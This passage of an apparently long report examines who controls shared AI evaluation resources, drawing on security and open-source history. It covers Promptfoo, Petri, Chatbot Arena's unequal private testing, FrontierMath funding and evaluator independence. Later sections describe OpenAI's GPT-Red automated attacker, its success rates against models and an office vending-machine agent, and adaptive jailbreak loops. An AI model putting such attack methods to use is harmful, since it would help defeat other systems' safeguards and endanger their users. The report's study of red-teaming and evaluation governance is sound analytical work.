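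Companies could also pay for access to the files and the scanners' results, and some sold security products without adding a scanner of their own. Richard Barger of the security firm ThreatConnect complained in Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security’s ‘Old Guard’ And New Generation* that they were "simply piggybacking" on established companies' detections. They paid for their subscriptions, so they were free-riding on their competitors' work rather than on VirusTotal.

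In May 2016, VirusTotal changed its terms to require any company that makes a scanner to add it to the public site before receiving other scanners' results through the data service (*Maintaining a healthy community*, 2016). New scanners also need a certificate or independent review that follows the practices of AMTSO, an industry body for testing standards.

The rule seems to have drawn in at least some of the newer companies that established firms might have used it to keep out. According to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*, the change looked at first like a coup by older antivirus makers, but at least four newer companies then joined AMTSO. VirusTotal (2017) later announced that Cybereason, a security firm of the newer type, had added its scanner under the policy.

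VirusTotal's restriction also mattered less to companies that could judge files for themselves, because it withheld only the verdicts. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told its customers that it would still receive every file sample and didn't rely on other companies' verdicts, though it had an obvious reason to reassure them. Companies without good analysis of their own had the most to lose.

A shared collection of attacks on AI models would resemble VirusTotal in that many people find attacks, the attacks go out of date, and everyone sees more by pooling them. But VirusTotal is a service that can cut off a company that doesn't contribute. Someone who publishes an adversarial dataset under an open licence can't take it back from a developer that has already downloaded it, so any duty to contribute would have to come before access.

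VirusTotal also forbids customers from using its results to compare antivirus products, because some products have features that may not work on its site. Safety benchmarks exist largely to compare models, so their users have a reason to distort the results, while VirusTotal's users mostly do not.

### When the owner closes the code

Nessus scans networks for security holes. Renaud Deraison had worked on it since at least 1998 and founded Tenable around it in 2002. In October 2005 he announced that version 3 would be free of charge but that Tenable wouldn't publish its source code.

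In *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005), Deraison complains that some companies were selling or renting out devices that ran Nessus, so Tenable was "fueling our competition". He also says "virtually nobody" had helped to improve the scanning engine in six years.

The first complaint is about rivals and the second about users in general. Most of the 75,000 organisations Deraison counted presumably contributed nothing either, but they weren't selling his code to his customers. Tenable might still have closed the engine if every user had contributed a little but the rivals had kept selling the code.

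Outsiders had done some work on other parts of Nessus. Greenbone, the company behind Nessus's open successor, says developers from two German firms were contributing client tools, the programs people use to operate the scanner. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) supported most of that work. Deraison's complaint was about the engine, which was harder to write and which Tenable most needed to improve.

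In *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*, Fyodor (2005) declined to take sides on Tenable's decision. He wrote Nmap, another popular network scanner, and kept it open. He thought the most useful lesson lay in the lack of contributions, and asked users to report bugs, write documentation or answer newcomers' questions. He argued that unpaid projects needed hundreds or thousands of volunteers, each doing a little, to compete with companies that employed hundreds of programmers.

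Tenable couldn't withdraw the open version that people already had. Tim Brown soon announced a fork, a separate version built from the existing code, according to Linux Magazine's *Exploring the OpenVAS vulnerability scanner*. Several forks appeared in 2006, but Greenbone says only this one, OpenVAS, has stayed active. It made little progress until Greenbone's founders set up the company in late 2008.

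OpenVAS gave small users an open scanner again, though this took several years and some public money. The German government has since signed a framework contract for Greenbone's commercial products, which the BSI says have a fuller data feed than the community version. Users can inspect the scanner's code, but they have to pay for the fullest information about what to scan for.

Elastic had a similar quarrel with Amazon, a much richer company that began selling Elasticsearch as an online service in 2015. In a January 2021 post titled *Amazon*, Elastic accused the company of misusing its trademark and wrongly suggesting that the two had built the service together. Elastic also believed that Amazon's version of the software contained code that a third party had copied from Elastic's commercial products. It therefore replaced its open licence with a choice of two restrictive ones, to stop companies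 from selling Elasticsearch as a service without its cooperation.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rejected this account. Its *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* links to nine changes that Amazon had offered to the Elasticsearch project and counts more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the open search library on which Elastic built its product. In 2018 Elastic had promised never to change the licence on its open code. Amazon then started a fork, which became OpenSearch.

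In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) found that Elastic's employees wrote 96% of the lines added to Elasticsearch in the year before the new licence. Only three outsiders made ten or more contributions, and together they wrote less than 1% of the lines. Amazon had helped, but Elastic had done nearly all the work on Elasticsearch itself.

Elastic lost few outside contributors when it changed the licence because it had few to begin with. The database company Redis had many more. In the year before it adopted restrictive licences in March 2024, regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the changes to its software. None of them contributed regularly in the six months after the change. Many people moved to a fork called Valkey, where 18 of the 29 regular contributors had previously worked on Redis.

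Foster's comparison suggests that outside contributors give an open project some protection, because its owner has more to lose by closing it. Inspect has hundreds of contributors, but a few employees can still write nearly all the code in a project like that, so the share of the work that outsiders do would be more useful to know than the number of contributors.

It isn't clear that closing the code made any of these companies richer. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) compares four listed companies, including Elastic, that restricted the licences on some of their software. Revenue kept growing after the changes, but not noticeably faster than before. One of the four had no public figures from before its change, and nobody can know how the companies would have done under their old licences. Three of them, including Elastic, were RedMonk's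 clients.

When Elastic added an open licence again in August 2024, it said the restriction had "worked" because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and customers were less confused about who made what. The two companies had settled their trademark dispute in 2022. Elastic may have achieved its aim without any visible effect on its revenue growth.

Amazon's fork gradually gained other contributors. Foster found that Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the new lines in OpenSearch's first year and 63% in the year before September 2024, when Amazon handed the project to the non-profit Linux Foundation. A year later, OpenSearch reported contributions from more than 400 organisations. But its leading members are still large companies. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSearchCon North America 2026 to Showcase Five Years of Innovation* names AWS, IBM, SAP and Uber.

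Users had to decide whether they could accept the new licence or should move to other software. This was probably harder for a small company with no lawyer and one database engineer than for Amazon, which could afford to maintain its own version.

The owner of open evaluation software could also close future versions, which is one reason it matters who controls tools such as OpenAI's Promptfoo, or Petri, which Anthropic has handed to an outside organisation. But most publishers of this software face less commercial pressure than Tenable and Elastic did. UK AISI has no shareholders, and Anthropic earns its money from models. A start-up that sells AI security testing is in a position much more like Tenable's.

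Forking also works less well for a test than for a database. A company that moves from Elasticsearch to OpenSearch mainly needs its searches to keep working. But if two groups maintain different versions of a safety benchmark, its users may no longer be able to compare their scores.

### Everyone uses it and hardly anyone pays

OpenSSL encrypts the connections between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers steal passwords and private keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites. Android also used OpenSSL by default, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices in 2014.

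OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had at most one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, explained the problem in an essay that ZeusNews reposted. The project's foundation sold its developers' time at $250 an hour and had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on. In the week after the news broke, roughly 200 people donated about $9,000, enough for 36 hours of work at that rate.

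Marquess blamed large companies that put OpenSSL in products they sold, asked for free advice and "never lifted a finger" to help. Some customers paid, but almost always for something specific, such as a new feature, and hardly anyone paid for routine work such as code review. The US Department of Defense had funded security certification for a decade, but Marquess said this did nothing for the overall quality of the code.

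This was free-riding, but it hurt the free-riders too, since Heartbleed exposed rich companies as well as poor ones. The rich companies were better able to respond, though. Walden cites research showing that the 100 most popular sites had installed the repair within 48 hours, while less popular ones took longer. Google later made its own fork of the code for Android and Chrome, whereas a small company was more likely to have to wait for the shared version to improve.

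Within weeks, the industry set up a fund for software that the internet depends on. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) names Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the first backers. The fund paid for a security audit and for two people to work on OpenSSL full-time for three years. By the end of 2016, the number of changes per month had tripled.

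Researchers also reported 110 vulnerabilities in the five years after Heartbleed, up from 66 in the roughly 16 years before it. Walden concludes that a low count is weak evidence of security, because it may only mean that few people have looked. Likewise, a lack of published safety failures is weak evidence that a small developer's model is safe if nobody outside the company has tested it.

The industry's money was temporary. OpenSSL (2023) says that sponsorship was too small and unstable to hire people, and that support contracts had been its main source of income since 2020. By August 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, which helped to pay eight full-time consultants. Companies that wouldn't donate would apparently pay for technical help, continued fixes to old versions and a certificate for their products.

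Inspect Evals resembles OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Its maintainers are short of money, and many organisations rely on it, but each would rather someone else paid. However, UK AISI has supported Inspect Evals from the start, whereas OpenSSL had no such public sponsor for its routine upkeep.

Faults in evaluation software may also be easier to ignore. Heartbleed frightened companies because attackers could use it to steal their secrets. A fault in a safety test might only make an unsafe model look acceptable, and if nobody notices, there is no crisis. Maintainers therefore can't count on one to bring in money, even if the neglect is just as serious.

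### Paying to keep genetic data public

In the early 1990s Human Genome Sciences and Incyte were building private databases of human gene fragments. In September 1994 the drug company Merck announced it would support Washington University in St. Louis in producing such fragments for public use. The university published the data immediately and gave nobody early access, according to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996). By early 1996 the project had supplied over 75% of the human gene fragments in the main public database.

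Merck had commercial reasons to pay for data that its competitors could also use. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, suggests that drug companies wanted university scientists to do the basic research with public funds so that the companies could develop products sooner. Genetic data complemented Merck's drugs, much as a free web browser complemented Netscape's servers.

Merck may also have hoped to stop its rivals from owning the genes. Nobody can patent something that is already public, and a published fragment might count as prior art, the existing knowledge that an invention has to go beyond. Merck was well behind the two private databases when it began, and Eisenberg observes that those who praise the public domain in such races are often the ones who are behind. But Eisenberg thought the fragments were unlikely to block patents on whole genes.

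Incyte's private database business survived the arrival of free data. BioWorld reported that Incyte had ten drug companies as subscribers about two years after Merck's announcement. They presumably paid because Incyte's database contained data or tools that they couldn't get free.

In 1999 several drug companies formed the SNP Consortium with IBM, Motorola and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. SNPs are places where a single letter of DNA varies between people, and some help explain why a drug works for one patient and harms another. Morgan (2003) reports in *New Paradigms in Industry* that the drug company Glaxo expected a private map of 150,000 SNPs to cost $250 million. The consortium mapped about 1.25 million on a budget of $44 million.

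That works out at about $35 per SNP instead of nearly $1,700. Cooperation may not explain the whole difference, because Glaxo's figure was only an estimate and the work may have become cheaper in the meantime. But with 14 members, the average cost was only about $3 million each, so a drug company could let thousands of outsiders use the map for free and still save a lot of money.

The consortium made its data public partly because American competition law might have caused trouble for a group of companies that kept it to themselves. Members also hoped drug regulators would more readily trust genetic tests based on data that other scientists could check.

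The members had to prevent others from patenting what they had found. They filed patent applications to record the date of each discovery, but gave up the right to exclude anyone from using it. They then released the mapped SNPs about once a quarter, to members and the public at the same time. Morgan was involved in the project through the Wellcome Trust and so wasn't a neutral observer, but the project also promised equal access in its published rules.

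Eisenberg points out that the delay left researchers who needed an unreleased SNP with only private collections to search. Immediate publication would have helped them, but it could also have helped a rival company complete a discovery and patent it.

Frontier developers have some of the same reasons to support open safety tools, which complement the AI services they sell. OpenAI and Google, for example, helped set up ROOST. Eisenberg also notes that in a race to collect information, a company that keeps its own data secret always knows at least as much as a rival that publishes everything. A frontier developer has the same advantage, because it can use every public test as well as its own private ones.

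A published safety test becomes less reliable if developers train on it, whereas a gene doesn't change when a drug company studies it. The SNP Consortium was fair because it gave everyone equal access at the same time, but releasing a safety test that way could make it less reliable for everyone at once. Equal and simultaneous access suits interpretability libraries and evaluation frameworks much better than test items.

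### Is software a commons?

People often call resources like these a commons, as in Cook-Deegan's *The science commons in health research* (2006). The best-known research on commons is by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that users could often look after such resources themselves, without dividing them into private property or handing control to a government. Successful groups usually knew who was entitled to use the resource, watched for cheating, punished it mildly at first, and let users help change the rules.

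VirusTotal's 2016 policy has some of these features. It sets out what a scanner company must contribute in return for the results, and gives members an address for reporting abuse. But VirusTotal wrote the policy itself, while members of the successful groups Ostrom studied helped set their rules.

The comparison works less well for software. Fishing communities need to limit how much people take because a fish that one boat catches is gone. Copying OpenSSL used nothing up, so limiting the number of users would have helped only if the excluded companies had started paying.

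Ostrom's ideas seem more useful for managing maintainers' time, which does get used up. Users could agree on whose requests come first and who pays for them.

Test items can be copied freely, like software, but they become less useful as more developers train on them, much as a fish stock shrinks when more people fish it. Developers might agree not to train on a test, but cheating would be much harder to spot than an unauthorized boat on a fishing lake.

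### When profit harms small users, and when it doesn't

Large companies can profit from shared resources without harming small users. When Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a service, small companies could still run the same code on their own computers. Amazon's service may even have helped those that had no engineer to do that. Similarly, a university laboratory could still use the SNP map after a drug company had used it to develop a medicine.

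Elastic's supporters could answer that the harm takes longer to appear, because a company that loses customers to Amazon may eventually stop improving its software, and then everyone loses. The worry is sensible, but Foster's figures don't show this happening to Elasticsearch. Elastic had 67 employees who contributed regularly in the year before the licence change and 99 in the year to August 2024. These figures don't settle the argument, since Elastic would say that the new licence protected it.

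Enclosure comes closest to capture, because one company gains control and can give itself better access than other users. But Tenable kept Nessus free of charge, so a small company that only wanted to scan its network could still use the new version, though it lost the right to study and change it. Free-riding amounts to capture only when the resource ends up serving mainly the free-riders. OpenSSL's corporate users benefited greatly but contributed little, yet everyone else had the same software, including its faults. Merck and the SNP Consortium's members expected to profit, but they gave themselves no early access.

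By this standard, a frontier developer that uses Inspect every day and contributes nothing is free-riding, but it has captured Inspect only if the maintainers also put its needs ahead of everyone else's.

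## Are large AI companies gaining control of shared evaluation resources?

Large AI companies own, fund or get better access to several evaluation resources that other people rely on, but outsiders have so far lost little. OpenAI bought a popular red-teaming tool in 2026 and has kept it open, and Anthropic gave one of its own tools to a non-profit that year. Evidence of unequal treatment is stronger for a public leaderboard, where a few companies tested many more models than their competitors and received much more of the users' data.

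### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo tests a company's AI application by attacking it as a hostile user would. It sends messages through the application's chat window or API, records any attack that works, and uses the result to write a better one. Ian Webster started it in his spare time while leading language-model engineering at the chat company Discord. He and Michael D'Angelo launched it commercially in 2024 and raised about $23.4 million from investors, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

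OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would stay open source and continue to support models from many providers. The second promise matters to OpenAI's competitors. Teams at Anthropic and Google use the tool, according to a claim on Promptfoo's website that The Next Web repeats.

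Published figures for the number of Promptfoo users vary. Webster and D'Angelo counted more than 350,000 developers who had ever used it, 130,000 who were active each month, and teams at over 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies. The Next Web gave 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, but its figures date from July 2025, and those companies were running the enterprise platform. The later Fortune 500 figure apparently includes any company where a team relied on the tool, whether or not the company paid. Promptfoo supplied both sets of figures.

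OpenAI has kept the promises so far. According to Agent Security Index, the tool still had the permissive MIT licence on 9 November 2026 and received a code update that day. AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, lists support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as one addition since the purchase. The site counts 394 contributors, compared with about 248 in March.

The free version of Promptfoo allows 10,000 probes a month. A probe is one request to the system under test, so the limit covers 1,000 ten-turn conversations. OpenAI didn't introduce this limit. Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* already listed it in September 2025, and Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* gave the same number in August 2026.

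Promptfoo limits free use because it pays for the models that write some of the attacks and grade the answers. An open licence doesn't cover that hosted service. If OpenAI closed future versions, anyone who forked the last open one would have to supply their own models. Outsiders also can't inspect a hosted model as easily as code, so they would struggle to tell whether it graded OpenAI's products more leniently. There is no sign that this has happened.

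Users therefore still have the software, but its owner is no longer independent. Free users could also end up with weaker tools than paying customers. Promptfoo sells continuous monitoring and other features that the free version lacks, and OpenAI could put its best new work only into Frontier.

Other red-teaming companies have found buyers. Agent Security Index lists Zscaler's purchase of SPLX, Anaconda's purchase of Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Dreadnode. Zscaler and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Anaconda sells software for data scientists, so these deals don't give a frontier developer control over a tool for testing its rivals.

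### Anthropic gives Petri away

Two months after the Promptfoo announcement, Anthropic gave up control of its auditing tool Petri. On 8 May, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also works on Inspect, had taken over Petri's development. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory. It compared the move to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

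The two tools may have gone in opposite directions because Promptfoo had investors who expected a return, which start-ups often provide by selling to a larger company. Petri came out of a fellowship programme and had no investors to repay.

Meridian Labs has since done work that helps Anthropic's competitors. Its release notes (Meridian Labs) include fixes for problems Petri had with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. An add-on called Dish runs Petri's audits on coding agents inside their real software, and PyPI's *Dish* lists agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By contrast, the example in safety-research's *First audit*, a tutorial from before the transfer, uses Claude models as auditor, target and judge. Anthropic might have made the same improvements itself, though, because Petri could already test other companies' models.

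Anthropic still benefits from Petri. It can test each new Claude model with the tool while another organisation maintains it, and a good result for Claude should be more convincing when Anthropic doesn't run the project. Anthropic also wrote many of the original scenarios, so its ideas about bad behaviour will continue to influence the results unless users write their own scenarios.

It isn't clear how financially independent Meridian Labs is, because Anthropic doesn't say who funds it and there seems to be no public list of its donors. If most of the money came from one lab, that lab could still influence Petri by threatening to stop paying. But outsiders lost nothing in the transfer itself. They can still use the code, and competitors have more reason to trust it than when Anthropic was in charge.

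### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which now uses the name Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. Arena then estimates a strength for each model. If two models have strengths a and b, the first should win this share of their battles:

a / (a + b)

Arena converts each model's strength into a score. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%. The votes measure which answers people like, so the leaderboard isn't a safety test. But no safety resource has equally detailed public evidence on who gets access.

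Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million battles involving 243 models. They found that Meta privately tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Reka, a small start-up, tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. Developers could see how each version scored and publish only the best. According to the conference version of the paper, Meta released one of its 27 versions, which took second place.

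A developer can gain from submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best score, even if all the versions are equally good, because chance affects every score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

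Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that picks the higher score benefits from the noise. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes for each version would halve both the margin and this average overestimate.

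Arena also pointed out that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It rejected a simulated gain of 100 points because the researchers had chosen how widely the versions' scores varied. The simulation is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, although the gain should increase with the number of versions.

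A developer can also find a version that really does suit Arena's voters, and more votes won't remove that advantage. Arena considers this useful, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that wins votes may not be the one the public gets. In a April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. They promised to add the downloadable version and change their rules.

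### Who received the users' data?

Developers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%, and another 41 models that the researchers classed as fully open source had together received 8.9%.

Arena complained that the researchers had understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The two sides mostly disagree about which models count as open. The researchers' own shares for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

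Several practices made the shares unequal. Private versions of models took part in battles, so a developer that tested more of them collected more prompts. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, OpenAI's and Google's most frequently shown models took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and large laboratories often have several such models.

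A developer's access to Arena data also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to the model. If another company hosts it, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its model's battles. This particularly affects small developers who publish weights but can't afford to run a large service.

To find out how useful Arena data was, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of material, each with a different share of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

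| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copy trained on the most Arena data won more than twice as often on ArenaHard as the copy trained on none, but did no better on MMLU. That looks like benchmark overfitting, although MMLU asks multiple-choice questions and might miss a real improvement in conversation. Arena objected that another AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result didn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues write that ArenaHard rankings correlate very closely with human ones, but that correlation doesn't prove people would reward this kind of training as much as the AI judge did.

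Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena had its reputation to protect. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it had for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The researchers counted only four on the main leaderboard, and said Cohere had submitted them for the study.

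### What changed on the leaderboard

Arena's leaderboard rules as of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, fully adopt only one of the five changes Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Arena gives the developer the results privately |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | Every developer may test several, with no fixed limit |
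| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose battles mainly to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

If a developer tested a model on Arena before release, Arena now also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its original reply, Arena had planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. The new rule reduces the benefit of luck, but a developer that tests 27 versions can still learn more about the voters than one that tests a single version.

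Of the cases here, Arena comes closest to capture by large companies. Arena says every developer could test privately and that it had published this policy in March 2024. Even if everyone knew about the policy, it would favour companies that can afford to train many versions of a model. Small developers don't seem to have had an equal share of the data to lose, but they may have lost places in the ranking to models that benefited from repeated attempts. Readers couldn't tell how many attempts a developer had made to get a score, and the data that volunteers supplied went disproportionately to rich companies.

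### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and has privileged access to it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI can read all of these problems and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.

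Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. It had asked for permission to disclose the funding, but received it only when OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model. OpenAI said that o3 had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored under 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

A contractor for Epoch AI then complained publicly that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* and said the contract had prevented the organisation from revealing who paid. Epoch AI later said the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true if the contract only prevented Epoch AI from naming the company.

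OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if it kept that promise, it could have tested successive versions of a model against the solutions and chosen the best one, much as Meta could on Chatbot Arena, though there is no evidence that it did. Besiroglu told critics that a set of problems hidden from OpenAI would allow independent checks. But Epoch AI was still finalising that set after the o3 announcement, and OpenAI was going to receive the problems, though not the solutions.

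Other developers didn't lose access to the problems, because they never had it. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, so the benchmark might have been much smaller without the company's money. But the contributors lost the chance to decide whether to write problems for a company that builds AI models, and some might have refused.

### Who pays the evaluators?

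Policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the field's independence. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it, because the company can hire someone else next time.

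METR says it takes no money from frontier laboratories. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that philanthropic donors had committed about $38 million to Canary, a project with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. A year later, the maintainers of Inspect Evals, which METR uses, were trying to cover a shortfall of about $50,000 through Manifund. Donors seem more willing to fund a well-known evaluator than the shared software it relies on.

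Some donors have connections to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An investor could profit if an evaluator were too lenient with Anthropic, but there is no evidence that METR or RAND has softened a result for this reason. A donor worried about AI might instead want the tests to be as strict as possible.

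Personal relationships can also matter. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community is small and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to this work.

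Some White House officials and AI executives consider evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI. An evaluator that wants to please a company might report too few dangers, while one already convinced that AI is dangerous might report too many. Publishing the tests and transcripts would help outsiders check for both kinds of bias.

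Even with free evaluation software and no funding from an AI company, an evaluator isn't fully independent, because only the company can let it examine an unreleased model or internal records. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary openness was good but depended on "their goodwill".

AI companies help pay for independent research through the AI Safety Fund. It began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and private donors, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Universities have received grants for work such as testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can use computers.

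The Meridian Institute, which is separate from Meridian Labs, originally managed the fund. When the institute decided to close, management passed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies. The AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection might help researchers get technical information, but the fund's manager is no longer separate from the companies whose models applicants may want to criticise.

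## Does keeping part of a test or tool private change who benefits?

Yes, but the effect depends on what stays private. Hidden test items mainly benefit people who rely on the scores, such as customers and governments, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. A private attack tool mainly benefits its owner. Both kinds of secrecy can hurt small developers, who have fewer contacts to ask for access and less money to build a substitute.

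The other reason for secrecy is that attackers can use what defenders publish, though the danger varies a great deal. A criminal learns very little from a list of blunt requests for harmful information, but could benefit much more from a program that finds new ways past a model's safeguards.

### OpenAI's private attacker

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Training rewards GPT-Red when an attack works, and rewards the defending models when they resist and still finish their task. OpenAI used as much computing for this as for some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after initial training. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

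In OpenAI's copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The new GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but that figure makes the model look more robust than it is because it had trained against GPT-Red. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

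Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too dangerous for anyone else to use. OpenAI gives a milder explanation, saying that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't get the malicious skills it trained into GPT-Red. That reason is sensible, but keeping GPT-Red private also gives OpenAI a defence that its competitors lack. Competitors can read about the method, but a small developer couldn't pay for computing on the scale OpenAI used.

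OpenAI can share some of the benefit of GPT-Red without sharing the model. It used GPT-Red to test an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its malicious goals, and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses so that they could be fixed. A small developer would gain a lot from the same testing, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't offer it as a service.

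### Do shared attack tools help defenders?

Computer security has a long tradition of sharing attack tools. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point to Metasploit and Kali Linux, two well-known collections of hacking software. They accept that criminals can use such tools, but argue that defenders gain more because they can quickly find and fix flaws before a product is released. They want people who test AI systems to share their tools too.

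The evidence for this is thin. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work for the defenders' advantage and don't measure it themselves, which could be done by, for example, counting break-ins before and after a tool's release. The consensus that CISA described is also an opinion. But there seems to be no good measurement for the opposing view either.

The argument also assumes that defenders can repair what they find. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small code change, but Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and that a developer can't repair an open model once other people have downloaded it.

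An early version of OpenAI's GPT-Red found a new type of attack that worked at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This big improvement came with a newly trained model. A shared attack tool is therefore more helpful to developers who can retrain their models than to those who rent one.

Keeping a flaw quiet can also leave other companies exposed. Researchers told OpenAI about a flaw that let people extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed it. Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

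Security researchers usually publish general tools but tell the affected company about a new flaw first, giving it time to fix the flaw before they publish it. MLCommons, a non-profit that runs tests for the AI industry, cites this practice when it withholds the text of the attacks in its jailbreak test. It says that publishing them could enable malicious use.

A fixed list of attacks may not help criminals for long, though. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study by PRISM Eval, which found that techniques that beat one AI system were often less effective against others. The company's software also raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of changes. This suggests that a program that adapts its attacks is more dangerous than a fixed list. OpenAI therefore has a better reason to withhold GPT-Red than most benchmark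 developers have to withhold their prompts.

### A practice set and a hidden test

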